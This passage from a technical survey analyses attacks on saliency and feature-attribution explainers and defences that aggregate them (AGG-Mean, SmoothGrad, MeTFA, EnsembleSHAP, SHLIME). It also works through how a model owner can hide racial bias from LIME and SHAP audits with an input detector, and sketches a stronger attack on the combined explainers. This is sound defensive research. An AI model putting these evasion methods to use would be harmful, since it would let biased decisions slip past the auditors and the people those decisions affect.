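The attacker in these experiments minimizes squared error over all pixels and does not target the bright spots directly. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares this kind of attack with one designed to displace the top-ranked features. More than half of the tested models kept at least 90% of their top features under the squared-error attack. On one dataset, the ranking attack displaced about half of the top 50 features, while the squared-error attack displaced less than a fifth. According to the paper, a weak attack can give a false impression of robustness.

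The attack used a squared-error loss, which does not directly target the top-10% overlap, where the average's lead was clearest. An attacker who wanted to change the brightest areas of the average would put them into the loss directly, but nobody has published such an attack on AGG-Mean. The single explainers faced the same squared-error attack and lost much more of their overlap, so the choice of loss does not explain the whole difference. Still, 0.24 is the gain from one attack, and a better one could achieve more.

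The comparison also leaves out several explainers that might have done well. Rieger and Hansen excluded Grad-CAM, both from the average and as a competitor, because they focused on explainers that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. Their finding that the average beats every single method therefore covers only four explainers, all of which researchers already knew how to fool. Grad-CAM can be attacked too, since Zhang and colleagues note that their attack on CAM extends readily to it, and Baniecki and Biecek list an attack on it that changes the input. But without testing Grad-CAM under the same conditions, we cannot tell whether a defender should average three vulnerable explainers or use one that is harder to fool.

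Dombrowski and colleagues attacked smoothed versions of their explainers directly and found them substantially more robust than the originals. One version computes the explanation on a network with softplus in place of ReLU, and Rieger and Hansen object that this explains a slightly different network from the one that classifies. They left out SmoothGrad because of the computation it requires. Both are reasonable grounds for preferring an average, but the experiments don't show whether the average resists attack as well as either alternative.

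Rieger and Hansen's 2019 paper introduces a second combining rule, AGG-Var, which divides each pixel's average score by the standard deviation of the explainers' scores plus a constant, so pixels on which the explainers disagree get less relevance. They did not attack it, because a ratio whose numerator and denominator both vary is awkward to optimize. This might slow an attacker down, but the attacker could also optimize against the plain mean and check whether the result works against AGG-Var.

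### When averaging helps

Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging diverse explainers smooths the map, much as averaging over noisy copies does in SmoothGrad, but they give no derivation. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what the explainers must and must not share for averaging to work.

Suppose the attacker adds a small change d to the input of the smooth softplus network used in the search. Explainer j's map then changes by approximately Hⱼd, where Hⱼ is a matrix with one row for each score in the map and one column for each input value. For signed gradient saliency, Hⱼ contains the second derivatives of the class score, so it is large where the score curves sharply. The average map changes by approximately H̄d, where H̄ is the mean of the explainers' matrices.

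The norm ‖H‖ measures the worst case: the furthest the map can move per unit of input change. Norms satisfy

‖H̄‖ ≤ (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Hⱼ‖

so the average's worst case is never worse than the mean of its members' worst cases. It can easily be worse than the worst case of the most stable member. If three explainers have norms of 1, 1 and 10, the norm of the average lies between 2.7 and 4, and the defender would do better to use one of the stable explainers alone.

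When the explainers are equally sensitive, the benefit of averaging them depends on how their responses overlap. In the table, each of three explainers responds to one direction of input change by changing one pattern of pixels in its explanation, all with strength s. Directions or patterns labeled "different" are perpendicular, so they have no component in common.

| Sensitive input direction | Pixels that move | Worst case for the average |
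|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | s |
| Same | Different | 0.58s |
| Different | Same | 0.58s |
| Different | Different | 0.33s |

If the three explainers respond alike, averaging doesn't help, and the worst-case movement of the map stays at s. If they are sensitive to the same input direction but move different pixels, one input change moves all three maps, and each contributes s/3 to its own part of the average. These movements are perpendicular, so they combine to √3 · s/3, or about 0.58s. If both the directions and the pixels differ, the worst case falls to s/3.

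In the remaining case, the explainers have different sensitive directions, but their maps change in the same pixels. An attack along one explainer's sensitive direction moves its map by s and leaves the other two alone, so transfer is zero and the average moves by only s/3. An attacker who knows the mixture can divide the same total change among all three directions. Each map then moves by s/√3 in the same way, so the average also moves by s/√3, about 1.7 times as far as under the first attack. Rieger and Hansen give limited transfer as a reason why an ensemble should be robust. Limited transfer protects against an attacker who knows only one explainer, but even when transfer is zero, a defender can't tell from it how far an attacker who knows all three can move the average.

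Real explainers respond to many directions at once, with unequal strength. Saliency and Guided Backpropagation share most of their computation, so their responses probably overlap considerably. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, a single tiny change flipped both saliency and Integrated Gradients, so averaging those two gains nothing in that case.

The average's correlation gain was 70% of its members' mean gain. This figure is not comparable to the table's 58% and 100%, because those describe distances rather than correlations, the attacks moved the images by different amounts, and the linear approximation may not hold over 1,500 steps. Before deciding which explainers to combine, a defender could estimate the norms on the actual network for each candidate member and for the average.

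### Matching the average or matching every member

An attacker who targets the average also has an easier task than one who has to fool every explainer. Suppose the attacker has a target tⱼ for each explainer, and let rⱼ = hⱼ(x′) − tⱼ be the remaining gap between the map and its target. The formula for the error of an average applies to these gaps too:

(1/J) Σⱼ ‖rⱼ‖² = ‖r̄‖² + (1/J) Σⱼ ‖rⱼ − r̄‖²

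The left side is the loss for an attacker who must match every member's target, which is the adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues had in mind. ‖r̄‖² is the loss for an attacker who only has to match the average. It is never larger than the left side, and it can be zero even if no single map matches its target, as long as the gaps cancel. The average is therefore easier to attack than its members taken together, for the same algebraic reason that it is more accurate than its typical member.

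Matching the average imposes one condition for each of the map's roughly 50,000 scores. Matching all three maps imposes about 150,000 conditions, as many as there are color values to change, not counting the requirement that the network's output stay the same. These counts don't prove that an attack will succeed or fail, especially when the changes have to be small, but they suggest that an attacker who faces only the average has far more freedom in choosing the changes.

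A defender who publishes only the average therefore gives up a possible check. When an attacker moves the average to its target while the individual maps deviate from that target in ways that cancel out, those maps may look strange or differ from one another in unusual ways, and someone who inspected them could notice. Rieger and Hansen do not report what the three maps looked like after an attack on the average, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

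### Combined defences for classifiers

Researchers had already tried combining several weak defences into a strong one against a related problem, attacks that make a classifier assign the wrong class. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker who knows the defence. One was feature squeezing, which runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image as an attack if the three outputs differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against attackers who did not know about the defence.

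He, Wei and colleagues first tested the components of the detection scheme separately. On CIFAR-10, for every picture they tried, they found an altered version that still fooled the classifier after color reduction. This defence raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 0.214 to 0.945, but they judged the larger change still imperceptible. Smoothing did not make the attack any harder, with an average distance of 0.205. The full detection scheme, which combines the components, was not much stronger than color reduction alone.

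He, Wei and colleagues also combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently. An attacker needed only slightly more distortion to evade all three than to evade the strongest one alone. One reason may be that images made to evade one detector often evade others too. They conclude that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one.

Averaging maps differs from combining detectors in two ways. An attacker must evade every detector, but the individual maps in an average can miss their targets as long as the mean comes out right, so an average is the weaker kind of ensemble in this respect. However, an attacker who wants a wrong class needs to change only one label, while one who wants a particular heatmap has to arrange tens of thousands of scores. This creates more ways for the explainers to require conflicting changes to the image, so averaging them could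 help more than combining detectors did.

The method of comparison carries over more directly. He, Wei and colleagues attacked each component and the combination with the same optimization procedure, and compared how much distortion each attack required. For AGG-Mean, this would mean fixing the correlation gain that counts as a successful attack, then measuring how much the image must change to reach it for the average and for each member. If attacking the average took no more change than attacking its most resistant member, a defender could use that member alone.

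Later work on classifiers is more encouraging for large ensembles. *ATHENA* (2020) describes a defence built from classifiers that each train on a differently transformed copy of the data, such as rotated or compressed images. It reports that it was difficult to pick two or three transformations that work against every attacker, but its experiments suggest that weak defences complement one another better as their number and diversity grow. AGG-Mean has only three members, which all pass a signal backward through the same network.

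## Combining maps from perturbed inputs and different baselines

A defender who wants more than three members can get as many maps from one explainer as compute allows, by adding different random noise to copies of the input, masking different features, or comparing the same input with different baselines. These maps share the explainer's weaknesses, so the aggregate can't benefit from attacks transferring poorly between explainers. Any protection has to come from the fragility of the attack, because a change that alters the map at one exact input may have much less effect at nearby inputs.

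### A mean over noisy copies

SmoothGrad is the simplest case. With N noisy copies, its map is

h_SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ h(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from a normal distribution of width σ

Here h is gradient saliency, but the same average works for other explainers. Dombrowski and colleagues connect this average to their curvature result by proving that, for a one-layer ReLU network, averaging the gradient over bell-shaped noise gives exactly the gradient of the same network with softplus in place of ReLU. Wider noise corresponds to a smaller β, which lowers the limit on how fast the gradient's direction can change. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, for which they observed only that the two methods give similar-looking maps.

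In the max(x₁, x₂) example, moving the input from (1.001, 1.000) to (1.000, 1.001) changed the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, the first feature is larger in 50.3% of the noisy copies before the move and 49.7% after it. Averaged over many copies, the scores change from about (0.503, 0.497) to (0.497, 0.503), so the attack changes each score by about 0.006 instead of 1.

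Dombrowski and colleagues found the same effect on real images. When an attacker had manipulated an image without expecting SmoothGrad, increasing the noise added to the image restored the original map. When the attack targeted SmoothGrad directly, its map was more robust than the plain gradient map and about as robust as the map from a softplus network. The softplus map needs one forward and backward pass, compared with the 10 to 50 that SmoothGrad typically needs.

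### The test behind MeTFA

A mean gives every copy the same influence, including copies with extreme scores. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, proposed MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), which uses the median instead and attaches a statistical test to it. It works with any explainer whose scores run from 0 to 1:

1. Draw N noise patterns, add each to the input and compute a map for every copy. The default is N = 10.
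2. For each pixel, sort its N scores.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the median of that pixel's scores.
4. Average the scores inside the interval. The averages form the MeTFA-smoothed map.

The interval in step 3 comes from a coin-tossing argument. Let V be the median score a pixel would have over infinitely many noisy copies. Each copy's score has a one-half chance of exceeding V, whatever the distribution of the scores, so the number of scores above V behaves like the number of heads in N fair tosses. MeTFA uses the largest k for which the chance of at most k heads is no more than α/2, where 1 − α is the confidence level. The interval runs from the k-th lowest score to the (N − k)-th lowest.

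At the default settings, α is 0.05 and the chance of at most k heads must not exceed 2.5%. In ten tosses, the chance of at most one head is 11/1024, or about 1%, and the chance of at most two is about 5.5%, so k is 1. The interval runs from the lowest to the ninth-lowest score, and the smoothed score averages the scores strictly between them, the second- to eighth-lowest. With ten copies, MeTFA is therefore closer to a mean with the extremes removed than to a median. It moves toward the median as N grows, averaging the middle 15 scores out of 50 or the middle 21 out of 100.

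The same counting can also test whether a pixel's median score is above a threshold. If the median were at or below the threshold, the chance that the pixel's scores in all five copies exceed it would be at most 1/32, or about 3%. A test at the 5% level needs at least five copies. Gan and colleagues use this test to draw a second map, which marks each pixel as important, unimportant or undecided. They set the threshold for each image by splitting all the sampled scores into a high and a low group.

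This argument requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and it holds for small N. By contrast, an interval for SmoothGrad requires many copies because it relies on the mean being approximately normal. However, MeTFA's confidence level applies to each pixel separately. An ImageNet map has about 50,000 pixels, so 95% intervals could miss the true median at up to 2,500 of them on average. Gan and colleagues decided against correcting for this because doing so would require many more copies. By their formula, a correction would raise the minimum for a two-sided test only from 6 copies to 21, but at that minimum the interval would cover almost the whole range of scores.

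A larger limitation for a defender is that MeTFA's guarantee covers only the noise the defender adds. If an attacker has altered the image, MeTFA estimates the median over noisy copies of the altered image, so the confidence interval around that median can be valid while the map is wrong. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated sampling can also support guarantees against the attacker's change.

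### MeTFA under attack

Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA with CAM, LRP and MASK on 100 ImageNet images. They attacked CAM and MASK with Zhang and colleagues' ADV², which changes the predicted class while keeping the map the same. For LRP, they used Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which changes the map but not the class. The defender's noise moved each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. That is up to about 25 of 255 color levels, three times the limit that Kim and colleagues set for their attacker.

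One attacker knew only the explainer. The adaptive attacker also knew MeTFA and all its settings, and minimized

λ₁‖f_c(x) − f_c(x₀)‖ + λ₂‖x − x₀‖ + λ₃‖h(x) − t‖ + λ₄‖h_M(x) − t‖

where x₀ is the starting image, f_c the score of the class in question, t the target map, h the ordinary map and h_M the MeTFA-smoothed one. The table gives the average absolute difference per pixel between the map the user sees and the attacker's target. A larger value means that the attack fell further short.

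| Explainer | Without MeTFA | With MeTFA, attacker unaware of it | With MeTFA, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For CAM, MeTFA tripled the distance when the attacker was unaware of it, but the adaptive attacker reversed 58% of that increase. For LRP, the distance nearly doubled, and the adaptive attacker reversed only 7% of the increase. For MASK, MeTFA increased the distance by only about 15% against one attacker and 13% against the other. Gan and colleagues conclude that MeTFA weakens even an attacker who knows about it. Their figures support this for CAM and LRP, but the evidence for MASK is weak because the effect is small and they give no standard errors.

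These distances are hard to judge because the table lacks a reference value. In the ADV² attacks, the target is the ordinary map of the clean image. Smoothing would change that map somewhat even without an attack, so some of the added distance may have nothing to do with resisting the attack. For LRP, a useful reference would be the distance between the original image's smoothed map and the target. If that distance were also about 0.064, the attack would have failed completely, whereas a much larger distance would mean that it had largely succeeded. Gan and colleagues show one attacked picture of an abacus for which the smoothed LRP map again looks plausible, but they don't measure how close the smoothed maps come to the originals.

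An attack stronger than the adaptive one is also possible. The adaptive attack's third term pulls the ordinary map toward the target, although a user of MeTFA never sees that map. An attacker could drop this term and target only the smoothed map. At each step, the attacker would draw fresh noise, compute the maps for all the copies, select the same middle scores for each pixel as MeTFA does, and change the image to bring their average closer to the target. Keeping the noise secret would then help little, because the attacker would have prepared the image for the range of likely noise patterns. This attack should be harder because the target map has to appear on most of the noisy copies, which presumably takes a larger change to the image. Gan and colleagues don't report how much the images changed, so it's unclear whether the attacks they compared were equally strong, as with the results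 for AGG-Mean.

They did not attack LIME or RISE, another explainer that works by masking parts of the image, because existing attacks need gradients that these explainers don't provide. But Ivankay and colleagues' synonym attack on text needs no gradients, so the lack of an attack on LIME and RISE shouldn't count as evidence that they resist manipulation.

### Median or mean

As with different explainers, extreme scores from a minority of the maps have little effect on the median. Suppose a harmless pixel scores 0.1 on every noisy copy of the original image. An attacker changes the image so that the pixel scores 0.9, but the manipulation survives the noise on only some of ten copies.

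| Copies on which the attack survives | Mean | MeTFA with ten copies | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The median protects completely when up to four copies are manipulated and not at all when six or more are. MeTFA removes the two highest scores, so it tolerates two manipulated copies, but beyond that its score rises almost as the mean does. At the low end it removes only one score, so it protects slightly less well against an attacker who wants to hide a pixel.

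A median can also be worse than a mean. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, each noisy copy gives the first feature a gradient of either 0 or 1. The attack moved the mean only from 0.503 to 0.497, but it moves the true median from 1 to 0, because slightly more than half the copies give 1 before the attack and slightly less than half do afterward. Taking the median therefore restores the jump that the noise had smoothed away. With a realistic number of copies, the outcome depends mostly on chance. At N = 50, the MeTFA-smoothed score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 0.07 for SmoothGrad.

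Gan and colleagues prove that MeTFA's variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, but their proof assumes that some scores fall close to the median, which isn't true in this example. Gradients in real networks rarely take only two values, but in their implementation LIME scores each pixel either 0 or 1, so the median of its maps is a majority vote. If 51% of the copies mark a pixel as important, an attacker can change the result by changing very few of the votes.

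Experiments have compared MeTFA and SmoothGrad only under random noise. On ResNet-50, when Gan and colleagues added noise to the input and then applied each method, MeTFA's gradient maps varied about 5% less than SmoothGrad's with 10 copies and about 10% less with 70. This small advantage doesn't show which method better resists an attacker. Gan and colleagues did not test that, which would require running the adaptive attack on both the mean and the median of the maps from the same noisy copies, with the same limit on the change to the image.

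### Several baselines

Integrated Gradients offers another way to obtain many maps, because its scores depend on the baseline. One consequence follows directly from the formula, which multiplies each score by xᵢ − bᵢ. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), along with the option of averaging over several baselines. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this by drawing the baselines from the training data:

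scoreᵢ = average over b and α of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ

where b is a random training example and α a random number between 0 and 1. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary baseline, but the map still depends on the collection the baselines are drawn from. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, and the baseline (1, 0) gives the features 0 and 1. The average of these two attributions is (0.25, 0.75). Adding the baseline (0, 1) to the collection returns the average to 1/2 for each feature. Someone who chooses or poisons the baseline data can therefore still influence the map.

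There seems to be no published test of how an average over baselines holds up under attack. Dombrowski et al. attacked Integrated Gradients with a single baseline. He et al. tested a variant combined with SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy inputs rather than baselines.

The max(x₁, x₂) example at least suggests when such an average could help. The attack completely flips the scores for the baseline (0, 0), which is unusually bad because the whole path from it to the input runs along the kink where the gradient jumps. From the baseline (0.5, 0), the path stays on one side of the kink almost to the end, and the attack only moves the scores from (0.501, 0) to (0.499, 0.002). The baseline (0, 0.5) similarly keeps almost all of the score on the second feature. Averaged over these two baselines, both features score about 0.25 before and after the attack. If (0, 0) is also included, the attack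 moves the average from about (0.50, 0.17) to (0.17, 0.50), so a single badly placed baseline is enough to let the attack reverse the ranking.

Real networks have kinks everywhere, and the paths from all the baselines end at the same altered input. An attacker who knows the baselines could include the average of their maps in the attack's loss. It is unknown how much using different baselines would help against such an attack.

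### Votes on random subsets

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) starts from a classifier that combines many predictions. The classifier draws many random subsets of k of the input's d features, masks everything outside each subset, and has a base model classify each masked copy. It outputs the label with the most votes. Other researchers built such classifiers because an attacker who changes a few words or image patches can influence only the subsets that contain them.

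EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes as an explanation. Each subset that votes for the winning label gives 1/k of a point to each of its k features, and a subset that votes otherwise gives nothing. A feature's score is its average over all subsets, which works out as

scoreᵢ = (1/d) · Pr(the subset votes for the winning label, given that it contains feature i)

In effect, the method computes a very crude map for each subset and averages them. Suppose a five-word review contains the word "awful", the base model votes "negative" whenever its input contains that word, and each subset has three words. Six of the ten possible subsets contain "awful", so "negative" wins with 60% of the votes, and "awful" scores 0.2. Each of the other words also appears in six subsets, but only three of those contain "awful", so it scores 0.1.

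The five scores sum to 0.6, the winning label's share of the vote. But words that had no influence on any vote still receive half as much credit as the word that decided the outcome. Wang and Jia knowingly give up the rule that irrelevant features should score zero. They prove instead that the scores rank the features in the same order as their Shapley values for the voting classifier, so a user should rely only on the ranking, not the size of the scores.

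The guarantee applies when an attacker changes the classifier's label by changing at most T features. It gives a minimum number of those changed features that must appear among the e highest-ranked ones. Suppose the correct label leads by 80% of the votes to 20%. The attacker must switch at least 30% of all votes, and each switched vote must come from a subset containing a changed feature. The changed features therefore gain much of the credit for the new label. An unchanged feature can gain credit only from subsets it shares with a changed one, so it tends to rank lower. The argument holds for any attack within the limit, including one designed to keep the changed features out of the explanation.

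Wang and Jia computed this guarantee for three image collections. They treated each of an image's 256 patches as a feature and made 10,000 copies of the image, each with 95% of the patches masked. The explanation consists of the top 5% of patches. The table gives the average share of changed patches that the explanation is guaranteed to include.

| Collection | Accuracy without attack | One patch changed | Three | Five |
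|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ImageNette | 94% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

These values are high for a worst-case guarantee, but they may partly reflect images whose label the attacker couldn't change anyway. A subset of 13 patches contains at least one of five given patches about 23% of the time. Five patches can therefore switch at most 23% of the votes, which isn't enough to change the label of an image with a lead of more than 46 percentage points. The averages seem to cover all test images, including these. An average over only the images whose label an attacker could change would be more informative about the explanation, and it would probably be lower.

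The guarantee doesn't apply when the label stays the same, so it gives no protection against fairwashing. It also requires most features to be unchanged, whereas the attacks of Dombrowski and colleagues slightly change nearly every pixel. Finally, it depends on the votes on the original input, which are unavailable to a user who receives only the altered input. The guarantee can therefore be used to describe how well the method works on test data, but not to certify the explanation of a particular suspicious input.

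Wang and Jia also ran real attacks on text classifiers. In one, they trained the base model to react to a meaningless trigger word and inserted that word three times into each test text. On IMDb movie reviews, the five highest-ranked words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. In the other, they replaced words with synonyms until the label changed, and the results were close to those for Shapley values. The ten highest-ranked words contained 84% of the replaced words on short movie-review sentences, compared with 86% for Shapley values, and 53% on news items, compared with 52%.

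Both attacks try only to change the label, not to hide the altered words from the explanation. The results therefore don't test EnsembleSHAP against an aggregate-aware attacker, against whom it has only its theoretical guarantee. The comparison also favors EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia applied Shapley values to the base model instead of the voting classifier to keep the computation manageable.

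### The price in model evaluations

The table gives the number of passes through the network for one explanation, counting a forward pass and a combined forward and backward pass as one each. The Integrated Gradients figure is based on ten baselines with about 30 passes for each.

| Aggregate | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Three gradient-type explainers, as in AGG-Mean | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 10–50 |
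| MeTFA with gradient saliency | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients with ten baselines | about 300 |
| MeTFA with LIME or RISE | 10,000 |
| EnsembleSHAP on text | 1,000, all needed for the prediction anyway |
| LIME applied to the same voting classifier | 1,000,000 |

MeTFA multiplies its explainer's computation by ten. This matters little for gradients but a great deal for LIME and RISE, which Gan and colleagues ran with 1,000 samples per map. The perturbed copies are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can process them in parallel. EnsembleSHAP adds only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds if the voting classifier is already in use. Otherwise, the defender has to replace the original model with one that needs 1,000 passes per prediction, and the explanation then describes the replacement.

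Mixing different explainers therefore takes the least computation of the aggregation methods in the table. A defender who can run 30 passes could also compute all three AGG-Mean maps on ten noisy copies and average the results, though none of the experiments described so far tested this combination. An adaptive attacker would have to compute maps for the copies too. At 1,500 steps, the number Rieger and Hansen used, an attack on three explainers takes about 4,500 map computations, and an attack on all three over ten copies takes 45,000. This would slow an attacker down but not rule out an attack on a few chosen images.

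## Combining LIME and SHAP against a model built to hide its bias

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) studied the attacker that Rieger and Hansen left out, a model owner who wants a biased model to pass an audit. The auditor can't see inside the model, so they use LIME or SHAP.

Many of the artificial inputs that these explainers generate don't resemble real data. LIME adds random noise to each feature separately. SHAP replaces some features with values from a summary of the training data and ignores how features depend on one another. As Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) point out in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, this can produce a large house with the price of a small one. The owner trains a detector, which is an ordinary classifier, to tell such inputs from real records, and deploys the model

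e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model and ψ uses only harmless features. Real people get decisions from f, while the explainer receives mostly outputs of ψ, so its attributions describe ψ.

The main test uses the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The biased model f labels African American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The harmless model ψ uses one or two random features, added to the data as decoys. When f runs undisguised, LIME and SHAP correctly rank race first. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) report that the deceptive model shifted LIME's importance scores from race to the decoys for every defendant, but was less effective against SHAP. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*,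 Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) reran both attacks with two decoys. LIME never placed race among the top three features, but SHAP still ranked it first for 41.6% of defendants.

Part of the difference may come from the rule that SHAP scores sum to the model's output for the actual person minus its average output. If the detector recognizes every artificial input, f determines the output only for the real record, where all d features have their true values. If f(x) and ψ(x) differ, the Shapley formula divides the gap equally among the features, so race receives (f(x) − ψ(x))/d. LIME has no such rule and fits its linear model almost entirely to artificial inputs, so its score for race can fall to zero.

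### Multiplying the two scores

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to exploit this difference. They measured the detector's quality by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged inputs that are artificial and recall R is the share of artificial inputs that it flags. In their reading of the original results, which they replicated, a detector with an F1 of about 0.45 to 0.5 begins to mislead SHAP, but only a very accurate one misleads it completely. LIME is not misled until the F1 reaches about 0.7 to 0.75, and then it fails abruptly. They expected a combination of the two to work up to the same F1 as LIME and then fail as gradually as SHAP.

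Chauhan and colleagues' combination, BASIC SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, its accuracy (presumably the share of defendants for whom race ranks first) stayed above 0.8 until F1 reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. They conclude that BASIC SHLIME improves on both LIME and SHAP.

The improvement over LIME is smaller than that suggests. In their replication, the attack on LIME became sharply more effective only above an F1 of 0.75, which is also where the product began to fail. The product's advantage is therefore its slower decline beyond that point, and they give no figures for it in the text. The range above 0.75 matters most because the owner chooses the detector, can run LIME on the finished model before the audit, and would presumably improve a detector that was too weak to fool LIME.

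The F1 scores may also overstate how complementary the two explainers' weaknesses are. The original attack uses one detector for LIME's inputs and another for SHAP's, so equal F1 scores don't imply the same attacker. F1 also depends on the mix of test inputs. A useless detector that flags every input as artificial scores 0.67 if half of them are artificial and 0.5 if a third are. The thresholds of 0.45 and 0.7 therefore don't establish that one deceptive model would fool SHAP before it fools LIME.

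### Negative scores and zeros

Chauhan and colleagues chose the product partly because they took SHAP values to lie between 0 and 1, so that they could scale LIME's scores. SHAP values can fall outside that range, and they do in the paper's own test case. African Americans make up 51.4% of the defendants, so the biased model's average output is 0.514 if high risk counts as 1. Race is the only feature that affects this model's output, so its Shapley value must equal the whole difference between the output and that average: 1 − 0.514 = 0.486 for an African American defendant and 0 − 0.514 = −0.514 for anyone else. Nearly half of the defendants should therefore have a negative SHAP score for race.

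LIME scores can be negative too. In an example from *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, race has a LIME score of −0.42 under the biased model and 0.0 under the deceptive one. The table shows how such scores affect a product and a plain mean.

| LIME score | SHAP score | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

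In the first two rows, the product is the same, although both explainers give race a positive attribution in one row and a negative attribution in the other. An auditor who looked only at the product could not tell whether race raised or lowered a defendant's predicted risk. In the third row, the product is negative only because the two attributions have opposite signs, but an auditor could mistake it for evidence against the prediction. Ranking features by absolute value, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja do, avoids this problem if the auditor only wants to know whether race matters.

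Absolute values don't help with the last row, which is the case the owner aims for. Suppose the owner fools LIME completely and SHAP hardly at all. After rescaling, LIME gives race 0 and each of two decoys 0.5, while SHAP gives race 0.9 and each decoy 0.05. The product is 0 for race and 0.025 for each decoy, so race drops to last place. The mean is 0.45 for race and about 0.28 for each decoy, so race stays first. With only one decoy, the mean also fails, giving race 0.45 and the decoy 0.55.

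Chauhan and colleagues rejected a weighted average because it would lose information when LIME and SHAP diverge. In this example, multiplying the two scores loses more information than averaging them would. The product can rank race above a decoy only if race's SHAP score exceeds the decoy's by a larger factor than the decoy's LIME score exceeds race's.

This could make the product worse for an audit than SHAP alone. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja note that even a few explanations that reveal the sensitive feature would raise the alarm. SHAP produced many of these in Biradar and colleagues' test, even though the owner had built the model to fool SHAP. Multiplying SHAP's scores for race by a LIME score of zero would remove them all.

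### One detector for both explainers

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is limited because they built no detector aimed at SHLIME. They used existing detectors, each trained on the inputs of only one explainer. According to *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, models built to fool LIME are ineffective against SHAP, while models built to fool SHAP have a varying effect on LIME. SHLIME was therefore tested only against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP alone, not against one designed for the combination.

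They left that attack to later work because they expected each way of combining LIME and SHAP to require a completely different detector. The attack seems easier than that. The combining rule is applied only after the model has returned its outputs, so it doesn't change the artificial inputs on which LIME and SHAP run the model. A detector that recognizes both kinds of input therefore works whether the results are combined by product, mean or median.

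The owner could train one detector on both kinds of input, or keep the two existing detectors and use ψ whenever either one flags an input. Together, the two detectors catch at least as many of each explainer's inputs as the detector built for that explainer catches alone. They also wrongly flag more real people, who then get ψ's harmless decision. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of real records, the pair wrongly flags at most 20%, so at least 80% of people still get the biased decision.

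A simplified calculation, which is not from these papers, shows how good the detector has to be. Suppose there is one decoy, which affects ψ as strongly as race affects f. The detector recognizes a fraction a of LIME's inputs and a fraction b of SHAP's, and its misses are random. LIME then gets a mixture of outputs from f and ψ, so its scores for race and the decoy are in the ratio (1 − a) to a. For SHAP, the ratio is (1 − b) to b if we ignore the one real record.

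Used alone, LIME ranks race first as long as a is below 1/2. A slight improvement in the detector around that point reverses the ranking for every defendant at once, which would explain why LIME fails abruptly. If the detector has no false alarms, a = 1/2 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, a little below the 0.7 to 0.75 that Chauhan and colleagues report. The calculation doesn't reproduce SHAP's earlier and slower decline, possibly because some SHAP inputs differ from a real record in only one feature and are harder to recognize than others.

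The product ranks race first when

(1 − a)(1 − b) > ab, which simplifies to a + b < 1

The mean of the rescaled maps leads to the same condition.

| Share of LIME's inputs recognized | Share of SHAP's inputs recognized | LIME alone | SHAP alone | Product or mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | decoy first | race first | race first |
| 90% | 20% | decoy first | race first | decoy first |
| 90% | 90% | decoy first | decoy first | decoy first |

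Combining the two explainers therefore helps only while the detector is very poor at recognizing one explainer's inputs. In the second row, the combination hides a bias that SHAP alone would have revealed. The different F1 thresholds are weak evidence for a lasting benefit, because they show how good a detector must be to fool each explainer, not how hard it is to build one detector that fools both.

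No published test seems to measure how well a single detector recognizes both LIME's and SHAP's inputs, and no other combination of the two seems to have been tested against these models. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a similar attack, in which the attacker doesn't know which explainer the auditor will use and exploits weaknesses that common explainers share. Both LIME and SHAP have the relevant weakness because they run the model on unrealistic inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja defend the explainers by generating more realistic inputs, and they also gave their attacker the generators that the defended explainers use, which is the kind of test SHLIME still needs.

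### Other defences tested against the same models

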